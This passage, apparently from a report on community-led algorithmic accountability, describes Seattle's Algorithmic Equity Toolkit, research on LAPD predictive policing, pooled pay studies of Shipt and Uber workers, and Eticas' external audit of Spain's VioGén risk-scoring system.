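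The main weakness is that technical work can distance researchers from the people who asked for it. Ariana Mendible, one of the mathematicians, writes that much of the Williamstown project has been "somewhat siloed because of its tedious, technical nature", and hopes that residents can take ownership of it. Lee T. Gordon, an organiser who joined a few months after leaving high school, had too little experience at the time to bring in many activist groups.

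Funding was a problem in both partnerships. The mathematical institutes that hosted the teams did not always provide office space for community members, and money for their travel and stipends was sometimes hard to find. Some of the lab's current partners are unpaid volunteers. Some lab members have started a separate research group, partly so that junior staff can publish work that counts towards promotion.

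In the other partnership, in Providence, Rhode Island, the community had more control. Carrie Diaz Eaton, a mathematician who grew up nearby, was looking for a local organisation to work with, and her sister introduced her to the Woonasquatucket River Watershed Council. The council runs a programme for new community leaders in Olneyville, a largely immigrant neighbourhood that often floods. Diaz Eaton had learned to ask potential partners what case they "have to make over and over again" where data would help.

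The mathematicians expected to build a map of environmental data. Two of the programme's leaders, Jenny Mercado and María José Gutiérrez Paz, asked them to start with a list of community resources. They also wanted audio, because some of their neighbours speak Indigenous languages and cannot read Spanish. Mercado had struggled to help a nephew choose a school, so the team added information about schools, including how well each served pupils learning English.

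The team stored the data in the council's files and used free, open-source software. It had found an old online map that an intern had made for the council and nobody could edit any more. In Providence, the council can update the site itself or take it down. A grant from Diaz Eaton's college paid stipends to the programme's leaders.

Researchers without a personal connection to a community may need another way to begin. In *Bridging Research and Practice Through Conversation*, Russo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a working group of economists, computer scientists and engineers who interviewed more than 20 practitioners over three years, including a lawyer, a doctor and social workers. The group had no research question, and neither side expected to work together afterwards. Each member led one interview a year and wrote a blog post about it, and the practitioner had editorial control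 over the post. Many in the group found it daunting to contact strangers, and personal connections worked better. The practitioners worked with marginalised groups but were not necessarily members of them, so these conversations are no substitute for a partnership, but they let researchers hear about a problem before writing a grant application that commits them to a question.

### Directing a research body together

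Even a good partnership usually ends with its project, and the university then decides what to study next. Community members can influence that decision too if they help run a research organisation. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that one workshop participant praised the Academic Autistic Spectrum Partnership in Research and Education (AASPIRE), which involves Portland State University, Oregon Health and Science University and the Autistic Self-Advocacy Network, among others. AASPIRE studies questions that matter to autistic people, not automated decision systems.

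One participant described an academic body in disability advocacy that is an equal partnership between disabled and non-disabled researchers, and knew of no other like it. By this account, one co-director is disabled and the other is not. The research starts with questions that autistic people want answered, and research participants have decision-making power. Autistic people also have secure jobs there, although funders' rules make it easier to pay students than community members.

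This is one anonymous participant's opinion. The participant also said the collaboration had clear limitations and raised questions about several parts of it, but the workshop's report does not specify them. The report also does not cover who funds the partnership or what happens when the co-directors disagree.

Any body of this type seems likely to face difficulties. A director who holds the post for many years may come to speak for a whole group by default. Workshop participants wanted people to be free to leave a collaboration at any time, which is harder when leaving means giving up a secure job. A research body also needs long-term funding, which a county's benefit applicants are unlikely to find. An organisation that already represents disabled people or tenants would be in a better position, particularly if it could choose its own co-director.

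### Research that the community leads

In community-led research, academics may provide statistics, library access or a name that officials take seriously, and the affected people can end the arrangement when they like. Tenants and workers have run such studies. At the workshop, a participant described research that mapped the agencies, companies and databases involved in watching immigrants in the United States, and the links between them. The research helped the participant's organisation see where practice differed from official policy.

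The Providence project comes close to this model because residents set the priorities and the local council owns the data, but a mathematician proposed the collaboration. Community-led groups have the most freedom to reject a system altogether, but they often have the least money and little access to official records.

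## How does a co-designed project run in practice? The Seattle toolkit

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is a set of short guides that help community organisers recognise an automated decision system and question officials about it. University researchers and three civil rights organisations designed it together in Seattle between early 2019 and spring 2020. They built it around a city law that already gave residents a say on surveillance technology.

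### A surveillance law that overlooked algorithms

Seattle passed the first municipal surveillance ordinance in the United States in 2013. The ACLU of Washington, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, then campaigned for a stronger one, which the city council approved in August 2017. Other cities, including Oakland, have similar laws. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021), in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates*, describe how Seattle's ordinance works:

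1. The city publishes a Master List of its surveillance technologies.
2. City staff write a Surveillance Impact Report on each technology, and residents can comment on it.
3. A working group of community representatives assesses how the technology affects race and social justice.
4. The city council reviews the report and decides whether to approve the technology.

By one count in Government Technology, a trade magazine, 29 technologies needed approval, most of them used by the police, and each report took six to seven months. The law does not cover police body cameras.

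In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019), three of the researchers who later made the toolkit studied how the city carried out the ordinance. The staff in charge did not regard anything on the Master List as an algorithmic system, even though several tools used machine learning to read text or recognise faces. They thought about which data a tool collected and what that meant for privacy. An impact report with that focus could detail how long the police keep a photograph without stating how often the software misreads it.

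### What the partners changed

Talks began in May 2018, when the ACLU of Washington told the researchers that it needed technical experts to support its policy work. In January 2019 the researchers proposed a tool for policymakers, with a guide to identifying algorithmic systems and a checklist of warning signs. The ACLU of Washington became a formal partner the next month. Two members of its technology policy coalition also joined: Densho, which preserves the history of the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and CAIR-WA, which defends the civil liberties of Muslims in Washington state. The three organisations had already campaigned together.

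Most of the design work took place that summer in a University of Washington programme where students work on data projects with a social purpose. According to the UW eScience Institute, which ran the programme, the students submitted a new prototype every Friday, received comments from the project's leaders early the next week and revised it. They took drafts to the partner organisations and to five data scientists. In August they showed the toolkit to three paid panels of activists, who worked on racial justice, immigrants' rights and the rights of formerly incarcerated people.

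| Original plan | Change | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Consult affected people in panels near the end | Involve partners throughout | Community partners, February 2019 |
| Write for government staff | Write for community organisers and activists | ACLU of Washington, June 2019 |
| No particular occasion for use | Prepare people for the public comment period | Partner organisations, June 2019 |
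| Explain machine-learning concepts | Use simpler language and ask how people use the system | Partners in design sessions, July 2019 |
| Give users a checklist to complete | Give them questions to put to officials | ACLU of Washington and other partners |
| Long, detailed guides | Shorter guides that concentrate on harm | The three panels, August 2019 |

The change of audience led to several of the other changes. A city employee might be able to tick a box confirming that someone had tested a system's accuracy, but a resident at a public meeting has no way of knowing. The researchers therefore turned the checklist into questions that officials would have to answer. The partners also wanted the questions to be tough but answerable. Some dilemmas in the academic literature may have no solution, and asking about one might have stumped an official without getting the organiser any information.

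The change left government staff without the guide that the 2019 study had suggested they needed. Others have since written such guides. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) gives public agencies a short checklist for spotting AI. One question is whether the vendor's marketing uses words such as "personalized" or "adaptive".

The team found it harder to agree on simpler language. Katell and colleagues report that the data scientists wanted the guide to describe methods such as clustering and classification correctly, while the community organisers found these terms overwhelming. The students moved the more complex material to an appendix. Later the team added a fill-in-the-blank worksheet, because a flowchart of yes-or-no questions forced people to give answers that were too definite.

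The students also surveyed nine people from the partner organisations and grassroots groups before and after they read a draft. The UW eScience Institute's *Findings Usability Research on the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit* reports that most felt they knew substantially more afterwards, and that all felt slightly more comfortable about testifying. Many did not understand when to use the toolkit, because the students had never explained this. The survey was too small to show that the toolkit works, and some respondents had helped design it, but it did identify a specific problem for the team to fix.

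### What the researchers decided

The toolkit's credits, published by the ACLU of Washington, describe it as developed "under the direction of" the researchers' group. The researchers chose the original problem, which came from their earlier study of the ordinance, after asking the ACLU of Washington what it needed. But the organisation had asked for expert help with its advocacy, and the toolkit was the researchers' idea for meeting that request.

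The students also chose which groups to meet. They acknowledge that they did not have time to meet the whole coalition, and that the organisations they chose had more influence as a result. The panels could comment on a nearly finished draft but could not change the project's purpose, so they were closer to consultation than to partnership.

The face recognition demonstration began when the university institute hosting the students encouraged the team to build something technical, to suit the students' learning goals. It did not come from the community or the researchers' original plan.

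The ACLU of Washington had the most influence of the partners. It helped fund the project and later paid for a graphic designer. All nine authors on the 2019 paper came from universities, but three of the 16 on the 2021 paper were ACLU of Washington staff. The 2021 paper describes Densho and CAIR-WA as community partners and thanks the panellists, but nobody from either organisation or the panels is an author. Professional researchers and advocates therefore had the most control. Residents whom the police had watched or stopped took part mainly through organisations or for a single session.

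### Questioning a licence plate reader

The 2019 version consisted of an identification guide, a question-asking tool and an interactive demonstration of face recognition. An organiser could use the first two on the licence plate readers in Seattle's police cars. These cameras photograph the plates of nearby vehicles. Software converts each image to text, records the time and location, and compares the plate with lists of wanted vehicles.

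**Identification guide.** The guide separates tools that only collect data from automated decision systems. The yes-or-no questions in the final version include:

- Does the technology record input data or respond to it? Yes, it records photographs and locations.
- Does it make guesses or suggestions, or help people to make them? Yes, it guesses the characters on the plate and suggests which cars deserve attention.
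- Does it use other recorded data? Yes, it uses the lists of wanted vehicles.

The plate reader is therefore probably an automated decision system. A camera that only stored photographs would probably count as just a surveillance tool.

The question-asking tool separates two kinds of failure. A technical failure means the system does not work as it should. Katell and colleagues give the example of licence-plate readers that cannot tell which state issued a plate, so a driver from Arizona could be mistaken for one from Pennsylvania. The toolkit suggests asking whether anyone independent has tested the system's accuracy and how its operators learn to recognise errors.

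*Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR) Patrol Report 2024* (2025), by Seattle's police watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that about 25 percent of the alerts from parking officers' readers in 2024 were misreads, such as an "8" read as a "B". This is a share of the alerts, not of all the plates scanned, and officers have to check each alert before acting on it. An organiser might then ask whether patrol officers check as carefully when the alert concerns a stolen car, since a mistaken police stop can do far more damage than a mistaken parking ticket.

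A social failure is a harm the system causes when it works as intended. A perfectly accurate plate reader would find every car on a list of unpaid tickets, and many of the drivers would be unable to pay. Katell and colleagues point out that such debts are linked to race and poverty. The reader also records the movements of people who are on no list. Seattle police data that the University of Washington Center for Human Rights obtained through records requests show that the system logged 93,490 possible plates in one week. CAIR-WA had told the students that surveillance technology was being used to track Muslims unfairly, and a more accurate reader would make such tracking more effective. For social failures, the toolkit's question is whether anyone will use the data for a purpose other than the original one.

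Some questions have no answer yet. Five of Seattle's 58 neighbourhoods accounted for about half of the alerts that parking officers confirmed in 2024. The inspectors could not tell whether officers had scanned those streets more often or more people had parked illegally there, because they lacked good records of where the officers' vehicles had been. Organisers can use unanswered questions too. Krafft and colleagues suggest that a technology may be unnecessary if officials cannot answer questions about it, and that the city could reject it.

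The third part, a face recognition demonstration, shows how a threshold works, though it does not apply to plate readers. Users choose a celebrity's photograph and set the minimum similarity score that counts as a match. The software matches the celebrity with strangers if the score is too low and misses other photographs of the celebrity if it is too high.

The students used OpenFace, a free face recognition program, to compare ten photographs against a database of 60. Celebrities with darker skin tended to get higher similarity scores, so a single threshold would produce more false matches for them. Ten photographs are far too few to measure this difference, but the result agreed with larger studies.

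### Release and later use

The ACLU of Washington (2020) published the toolkit in May 2020. Its announcement does not list the demonstration, but the flowchart and the questions remained, alongside the worksheet and a map of how the parts of an automated system fit together. The worksheet is for collecting what the vendor, the government and others have written about a technology, and for separating its intended uses from possible misuses.

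A month later, the team tried out the toolkit with members of the wider coalition who had not seen it before. In a one-hour video call, the team introduced each tool in less than a minute. The members then applied the toolkit to a pretrial risk score, a face recognition app or a COVID contact-tracing app. Most members found the questionnaire very useful, and some were surprised by how many technologies the flowchart classed as automated decision systems. Two people working on state legislation said the toolkit would inform their campaigns, and another planned to share it.

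This is encouraging but weak evidence that people use the toolkit. The toolkit's makers had chosen the three technologies in advance and were listening to the answers, and the members were already campaigning on these issues. Krafft and colleagues report what people intended to do, but no case of anyone using the toolkit at a hearing or in a written comment.

Public comment has also had limited influence on the council. *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (Oron, 2023) describes a February 2023 meeting at which the council unanimously approved six police technologies. Community members complained that it had ignored advice from advocates and the city's own working group. The Urbanist, a local news site, reports that the police later expanded their plate readers from 11 vehicles to 360, and that the council approved new street cameras despite objections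 from the working group and the city's Office of Civil Rights. Better questions can improve residents' comments, but the ordinance lets the council disregard those comments.

### Three lessons, tested on one project

*Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity* (Katell et al., 2020) draws three main lessons from the work. The first is that many meaningful ways to make algorithmic systems fairer are not technical. The project gives this some support, since the partners steered it away from machine-learning concepts and the list of questions was the most popular part of the pilot. But these partners were advocacy organisations preparing for public meetings, so they were always likely to prefer questions to software. Nobody compared the toolkit with a technical alternative, such as a statistical test of a particular system. The questions also depend on someone else's technical work.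 An organiser can ask how often a reader makes mistakes, but the 25 percent figure came from inspectors with access to the city's records.

The Seattle project only partly supports the second lesson, that community organisations get the most value from local materials rather than general ones. The Seattle partners wanted help with a particular step in a particular law, and the team adapted the questions to it. Local materials suited these organisations, but the team did not test whether general ones would have served them worse. The flowchart is also general enough to apply to housing software or a spreadsheet, and the ACLU of Washington invited other groups to adapt the whole toolkit.

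Other organisations have since taken a more general approach. ACLU's *Algorithmic Accountability Resource for Civil Rights Advocates* (2023) lists questions about risk scores that advocates can use in any city. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, offers a kit for consulting affected communities, with some scripts and consent forms in Spanish. The Seattle team wanted to translate its toolkit but could not find the money, so for language reasons a Spanish-speaking group in Seattle may find Data & Society's kit more useful than the local one.

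The third lesson is that talk of bias suggests better data as the solution, and can obscure the question of whether to use a system at all. The demonstration showed that face recognition makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people, so users could easily conclude that the software only needed improving. The team added case studies and quotations from partners who objected even to accurate face recognition. The published questionnaire goes further, and warns that a system may be "too invasive or risky by design", which is reason enough to reject it.

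Events in Seattle since then support this lesson, though they have no documented connection to the toolkit. Mayor Katie Wilson halted the police's plate readers in March 2026 as part of a review of the city's surveillance tools, according to Axios' *Seattle pauses plate reader surveillance* (2026). Later that month, after researchers found federal agencies gaining access to sensitive information from such readers, the state limited how long police can keep the data and with whom they can share it. In April the readers were still off, and more than a dozen community groups wanted them shut down for good. The readers would have caused the same alarm even if they had never misread a plate. The toolkit became less helpful on this subject during its design, when the team cut back its questions about privacy and data security because Seattle already had policies for both.

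## What can people learn about a system they cannot inspect?

An organiser in Seattle can use the toolkit to ask how often a plate reader makes mistakes, but officials may not know the answer or may refuse to give it. People then have to gather the evidence themselves, usually without seeing the system's code or its owner's data. They have four main methods, and most projects combine more than one.

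| Method | What people use | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records requests | Laws that give the public, or the person concerned, a right to documents and data | Written rules, contracts, and how often officials used a system | Anything the agency withholds or never wrote down |
| Testimony | Interviews, surveys and public meetings | What happens to people before and after a decision | How common each experience is |
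| Pooled data | Receipts, letters or account records from many people | Patterns that no one person could see | People who did not contribute |
| Mapping | Contracts, announcements and released documents | Which agencies, companies and databases lie behind a decision | How accurate the decisions are |

The county's flagged applicants could use all four. One applicant's letters show only that the county withheld that family's payment for six weeks. Letters from fifty applicants would show how long a delay usually lasts. A records request might turn up the county's contract with the company that built the score.

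### Police records and residents' accounts in Los Angeles

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is an activist group based in Skid Row, a district of Los Angeles where many homeless people live. It wants to abolish the police, and studies the data systems of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) as part of that campaign. This research is community-led because activists choose the subjects and publish the findings themselves. The coalition also expects other people's research to be thorough. In its open letter *Predictive Policing* (2016), it criticised a report by Upturn, an advocacy organisation in Washington, D.C., for moving ahead too soon without a thorough investigation.

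The coalition's early work included a 2013 study, *The People's Audit*, of suspicious activity reports, in which police record behaviour that somebody thinks might point to a crime. By the coalition's count, 176 of the reports it obtained, or 51 percent, fell short of basic standards and turned out to be unfounded. Of the 164 that identified a person's race, 22 percent concerned Black people, who make up 9 percent of the city's population. These figures imply a total of about 345 reports, so fewer than half identified anyone's race, and the true share concerning Black people could be higher or lower than 22 percent. The missing entries don't affect the finding that half the reports were unfounded.

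The coalition then turned to predictive policing, which uses past data to decide where or on whom the police should concentrate. The LAPD had two such programmes. According to the coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities*, Operation LASER was an internal programme built on Palantir software, and PredPol was a commercial product developed by professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked closely with the department. LASER identified "high risk" individuals, while PredPol produced daily reports on where to expect crime.

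Neither programme was open to inspection, so the activists filed public records requests and sued the department when it failed to release some of the records. This got them LAPD documents, crime reports and maps, according to Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting on the long shadow of the LAPD's data-driven policing programs*. They also surveyed residents and collected testimony, and in May 2018 they combined this material in *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*. The survey suggested that a very small share of residents bore the brunt of police stops, and the activists argued that the software was part of a "racist feedback loop", The Intercept (2018) reported.

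Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 thefts a month, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and record 40 thefts there and 20 in the second. Software that learns from these records will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky and keep sending more patrols there, and those patrols will keep recording more thefts. This feedback loop would make the predictions look correct to the police, although both neighbourhoods have the same number of thefts.

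The coalition's evidence fits this account but does not prove it. Documents can show how the department chose its targets, and a survey can show that stops are concentrated on a few people. Neither measures how much crime each neighbourhood actually has, which researchers would need to know to tell a feedback loop from an accurate prediction.

At the coalition's request, the LAPD's inspector general examined the programmes, and the resulting 2019 report covered LASER, PredPol and a platform for surveying community opinion. MuckRock reported the main result under the headline *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The review did not test for the feedback loop, but it badly weakened the department's case for the software, because the department could not show any benefit to weigh against the coalition's complaints.

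The LAPD has since discontinued both programmes. The Center for Health Journalism says the coalition was crucial in raising awareness of the dangers and kept up constant pressure until the programmes ended. The activists also believe they helped to shrink the suspicious activity programme, which they still want to abolish. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, since the department faced protests, a critical inspector and the cost of the software at the same time.

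The 2018 report was not meant to achieve police reform or more transparency and oversight, according to Community Resource Hub's page on the report (2018). The coalition used transparency laws to get its evidence but did not think a more transparent version of the software would be acceptable. If an inspector had recommended better record-keeping, the activists would have regarded that as a failure.

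### Interviews across many systems

Our Data Bodies asked people about every system that held data on them, whereas the Los Angeles activists had started with particular police programmes. Its five members, including Virginia Eubanks, who has criticised Allegheny's scoring tool, worked in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. *Reclaiming our data* (Petty, Saba and colleagues, 2018) reports that they carried out nearly 135 in-depth interviews over three years with people from some of those cities' most marginalised neighbourhoods. The group combined the interviews with community organising, and describes its topics as re-entry (life after prison), fair housing, public assistance and community development.

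Such interviews can trace one piece of information across several agencies. Someone with an old conviction might find it in a tenant-screening report, then in a job application, and then in a file at the benefits office. An audit of any one of those systems would miss the other two.

Disabled people at a workshop in Cardiff in June 2023 described how flags from separate agencies can add up to harm. One speaker, Asher Wolf, explained that a state agency might flag a disabled parent's file to offer help. The health department and the welfare agency then add their own flags, and child protection staff who look at the file start to wonder about the family. Each agency thinks it is being helpful. *United against algorithms* (van Toorn, 2024), a guide to disability-led campaigns, calls this compounding harm. Another speaker, Marie Johnson, pointed out that nobody yet knows how large the combined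 effect is. Testimony can show that the problem exists, but measuring it would take linked records from all the agencies, which people in this position do not have.

Our Data Bodies turned its research into teaching material. After a 2017 conference, Tamika Lewis, its member in Charlotte, compiled short tips on data and algorithms from what local interviewees and workshop participants had told her, according to Allied Media Projects. Mariella Saba was developing related material in Los Angeles. Their work led to the *Digital Defense Playbook* (Gangadharan, Saba and Petty, 2018), a workbook of group activities, tip sheets and reflections on data and surveillance. One theme is the difference between being safe and being secure. A housing block full of cameras might be secure without the tenants feeling any safer.

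This kind of result differs from the coalition's. The project did not concentrate on one programme, so no single official review could have confirmed its findings, and there was no programme for a city to cancel. The 135 interviews also cannot show how many people in Detroit lost a home because of a wrong record. The benefit is in the questions that residents can now ask, but nobody has measured it.

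### From a receipt to a group estimate

Workers who are paid through an app have an advantage over people the police watch, because they get a record of every job. Workers have studied their own pay before. In the mid-twentieth century, American unions thoroughly reviewed employers' time studies, which set wages by timing each task, and contested them with counter-reports. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe a modern version of this work that they built with organisers among the workers of Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target.

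Shipt used to pay $5 for each order plus 7.5 percent of the value of the goods. In spring 2020 it began to test a new formula, which workers called V2. Shipt claimed that the new formula was fairer because it accounted for factors like distance and shopping time, but did not give workers a way to check. Many workers thought their pay had fallen. With help from Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports workers, organisers started collecting screenshots of workers' pay histories and typing the figures into a spreadsheet, which took many hours.

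The researchers proposed two ways to speed this up, a website or an automated text-message service. The organisers strongly preferred texting because many workers have no desktop computer. They also talked to workers one to one and took their concerns to meetings, where organisers and researchers agreed on five research questions. The service, called the Shipt Calculator, turned receipts into an estimate in five steps:

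1. A worker texts screenshots of their pay history.
2. Software reads the value of the goods, the pay, the tip and the date from each image.
3. It works out what the old formula would have paid for the same order.
4. If the real pay differs from that figure, it labels the order as V2.
5. For each worker, it averages the gap between the two figures over all their V2 orders. The researchers then compare the averages across the group.

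One order in the published sample had goods worth $68.09. The old formula gives $5 + 0.075 × $68.09 = $10.11, which is what the worker received, so Shipt was still using the old formula for that order. Another order had goods worth $187.55. The old formula gives $19.07, but the worker received $14.00, so this was a V2 order that paid $5.07 less.

The comparison is strong because it looks at pay for the same order under both formulas. If the team had compared average pay before and after the change, a busier season or larger orders could have explained the difference. The weak point is the software that reads the images, which sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 payment into $6. Such an error looks just like a pay cut, so the team excluded orders where the pay and tip did not add up to the recorded total. It also excluded very large orders and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders.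 These exclusions reduced the data from 5,684 orders from 201 workers to 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

Average pay rose by 57 cents an order under V2, Shipt's new pay formula, but 41 percent of the workers were paid less than before. Half of them lost at least 10 percent. The same people lost out week after week, so the losses were not just bad luck that would even out over time. Shipt's claim that the new formula was an improvement and the workers' complaints of a pay cut could both be correct. Neither side could have shown this from one person's receipts. The team found no link between a worker's state and the change in pay, and had too little other information about the workers to explain who lost.

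The study's estimates of hourly pay are much less certain. Calacci and Pentland counted a shift as the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day, so a long lunch or a job for another app would count as time worked for Shipt. By this measure, 35 percent of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage before tips.

Coworker.org published early results in October 2020 as *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. The results were worsening by then, with 60 percent of the contributing workers earning less under V2 in the latest week. Coworker.org also acknowledged in the release that V2 paid slightly more on average. On 15 October, a group of Shipt workers went on strike in Birmingham, Alabama, and demanded to know how the company set their pay. Calacci and Pentland do not claim that the figures caused the strike or report that the company conceded.

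The tool was less successful at making workers independent of researchers. Organisers could download combined figures for their campaign, but only the researchers had full access to the data, and they did the analysis. Two years later no workers' group had used the calculator without a researcher's help. Cooper and colleagues found the same division of labour in most of the computing projects they reviewed.

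### The company's share of a fare

Ride-hailing drivers know what they earned from a trip but often not what the passenger paid, and without that figure they cannot calculate the company's share, or take rate.

Suppose a passenger pays $30 for a trip and the driver receives $18. The company keeps $12, or 40 percent. The calculation excludes tips, which go to the driver, and tolls and taxes that the company only passes on. If $3 of the $12 was an airport charge, the company's own fee was $9, or 30 percent.

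A single trip is weak evidence of how much the company usually keeps, because it may set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, and its share can vary a great deal. On one trip the passenger might pay $30 and the driver receive $18, which leaves the company 40 percent. On the next, the passenger might pay $12 and the driver receive $11, which leaves it only 8 percent. Over the two trips, the company would keep $13 of the $42 paid, or 31 percent. If a driver complains about the first trip alone, the company can reply that it was an exception. Data from thousands of trips by many drivers can show the company's usual share, whether it has risen, and whether it is higher at busy times.

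Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, worked with a union in Colorado to build a tool that collects data on those trips. The union had tried and failed to get a transparency law through the state legislature in 2023. Some of its organisers believed legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could quote internal data.

Drivers changed the project twice before it began. They were most suspicious of the companies' bonuses, but the only way to record an offer was to take a screenshot within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving, so an organiser suggested studying the take rate instead. The researchers then proposed putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers immediately saw that a passenger who complained about the code could get them deactivated, which means losing access to the app and therefore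 the job. Researchers working alone would probably have learned this only after a driver had lost their income.

The final version uses Argyle, a company that retrieves people's work records with their permission. A driver signs up on a website, agrees to share data and links their Uber account. The tool collects the full trip history and calculates the share for each ride. Two researchers tested the figures by taking rides together, one as passenger and one as driver. Lyft's records did not include the passenger's price, so the study covers only Uber.

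The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed data on 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber's average share was 30 percent. It peaked at about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022, and fell to about 24 percent in 2024. These figures exclude rides on which Uber lost money, for instance because the passenger had a discount, which raises the average somewhat.

Calacci and colleagues conclude that Uber takes a larger share of the fare on airport rides and on rides at surge prices, which the company charges when demand is high. The evidence for this is mixed. They compared the most common share in each group, which was about 39 percent for surge rides and 27 percent for others. But the average share was nearly the same for surge rides (31 percent) as for all rides (30 percent), and it was slightly lower for airport rides (29 percent).

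Before seeing their own results, drivers guessed that Uber took 55 percent of their fares. It actually took 33 percent, and they thought 21 percent would be fair. The pooled data supported their complaint that the share was too high, but also showed that they had overestimated it. Some organisers were unhappy with such results and looked for ways to produce data that matched their members' stories. Anyone publishing a study has to report both findings, though a campaign may reasonably choose which to publicise.

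### What the fare data did for a law

Colorado's governor signed SB 24-75, the union's second attempt at a bill, in June 2024. Since February 2025, ride-hailing companies in the state have had to show, on one screen after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. Any driver can now calculate the company's share from those two figures. The law does not limit that share or set minimum pay.

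The evidence that the study influenced the law comes mainly from a 45-minute interview with two of the union's officers. The officers felt better prepared for the negotiations and believed the data had affected the wording. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any phrase in the law to their figures, and they suspect the officers were reluctant to criticise researchers they hoped to keep working with.

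The officers found averages less useful than examples of rides on which Uber had kept 80 percent or more. These examples make a vivid argument, and the pooled records prove that the rides happened. But such rides are exceptions, and a pooled study is supposed to show how common they are. The best use of the data might be to report an extreme ride together with how often rides like it occur.

By November 2024 more than 500 drivers across the United States had contributed over 800,000 rides. Other groups have used pooled records in similar ways. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organisation in California, led its own study of 55 drivers and 12,000 rides, and calculated that the drivers earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. *FareShare* (2025) describes a tool that helps labour organisers estimate the wages a driver lost through an unjustified deactivation. The tool also gets its records through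 Argyle. A union's staff began a three-month trial in December 2024 and were still using it when the paper went to the publisher.

All such tools depend on someone else's permission. Argyle could raise its prices or stop supplying the data, and Uber could change what drivers' accounts contain. Drivers also have to trust Argyle with their login, and a court could order the researchers to reveal who took part. Some drivers refused to join despite repeated reassurance from the organisers, so the sample may leave out the most cautious people.

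### The right to one's own data

European workers can also get data through privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, and the United Kingdom kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Uber drivers can therefore request years of their trip records from the company and pool them.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used pooled requests of this kind for a long-term study of Uber's pay and pricing in the UK. The researchers worked with members of the App Drivers and Couriers Union and with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get their data. Binns and Stein ran the workshops, met drivers individually, and did most of the programming and analysis. The researchers thank James Farrar and Cansu Safak of Worker Info Exchange and say the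 study would not have been possible without their advocacy, but do not list them as contributors.

Researchers disagree on how well these requests work. Calacci and Pentland point to notable successes, including a 2021 case in which a court ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to share data and explain some of their automated decisions. Calacci and colleagues, writing three years later, stress that companies often failed to comply with Worker Info Exchange's requests and that drivers could do little about it. Both accounts may be right, because a group with lawyers can enforce a right that a single driver cannot.

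Even a complete reply contains only what the company chose to record. Its files might show the minute each trip started but not the half-hour a driver spent looking for a toilet. In the 2021 case, Uber also argued that it might have to withhold some location data to protect passengers' privacy, though drivers can record their own location on their phones. Workers who collect data themselves can choose what to measure, but this takes much more work.

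### When the owner refuses: domestic violence scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner is likely to be attacked again. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the software calculates a score that affects how much protection she gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, first contacted the interior ministry about VioGén in 2018 but got a meeting only after a member of parliament intervened. It later offered to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry never accepted.

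In 2021 Eticas therefore began an audit without the ministry's help. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) combines two kinds of evidence. Eticas' partner, the Ana Bella Foundation, runs a network of more than 27,000 women who have survived gender violence. Through it, Eticas found and interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén. It also surveyed seven lawyers and interviewed two people from the foundation.

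The other evidence came from public court records on 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. Eticas kept the 475 cases from 2009 to 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. Only 126 of those women had previously reported violence to the police. The rest, nearly three-quarters, had never received a score, so improving the formula could not have helped them.

Eticas could not get the real scores, so for the 126 women, it counted a case as missed if the woman had reported violence but had no police protection. This was a sensible but imperfect substitute. A woman may have lacked protection because a judge refused an order rather than because her score was low. Homicide records also contain no information about women who received a low score and stayed safe.

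In interviews, more than 80 percent of the women described difficulties with the questionnaire, a problem the statistics could not reveal. The software can only be as good as the 35 answers the officer marks, and these depend on whether a frightened woman understands the questions and whether the officer believes her. After an officer called her a liar, one woman left the police station and waited for the next shift. Filing her report took from four in the afternoon until four in the morning. Another woman had to travel to a different city to get her complaint accepted, and was scored as high risk there.

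Later evidence supports part of the audit. Eticas relied on a 2014 study for its claim that officers leave the software's score unchanged 95 percent of the time. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), Spanish officials gave about the same figure a decade later. The article also describes a judicial review of the homicides of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed. VioGén had scored the risk to 55 of them as negligible or low.

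That number is alarming, but it needs to be compared with the share of all women reporting violence who get a low score. If most of them do, many of the deaths will be among women with low scores even if the system is fairly good at ranking risk. Eticas put the share of cases in the lowest category alone at about 45 percent. The ministry could settle how well the system ranks risk by publishing how many women in each category were attacked again. Women could also use those figures to judge how far to rely on their own scores.

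Eticas chose the audit's method and did the analysis, while the foundation helped to find the women and gave its views, so the audit was not survivor-led. *Community-led AI Audits*, a later guide by three people from Eticas (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum), sets out a nine-step process in which communities would share every decision, from the choice of system to the recommendations. Its own examples mostly fall short of being community-led. In one, an association in Jerez recruited people with Down syndrome, who donated data so that Eticas could test an insurer's face-scanning software.

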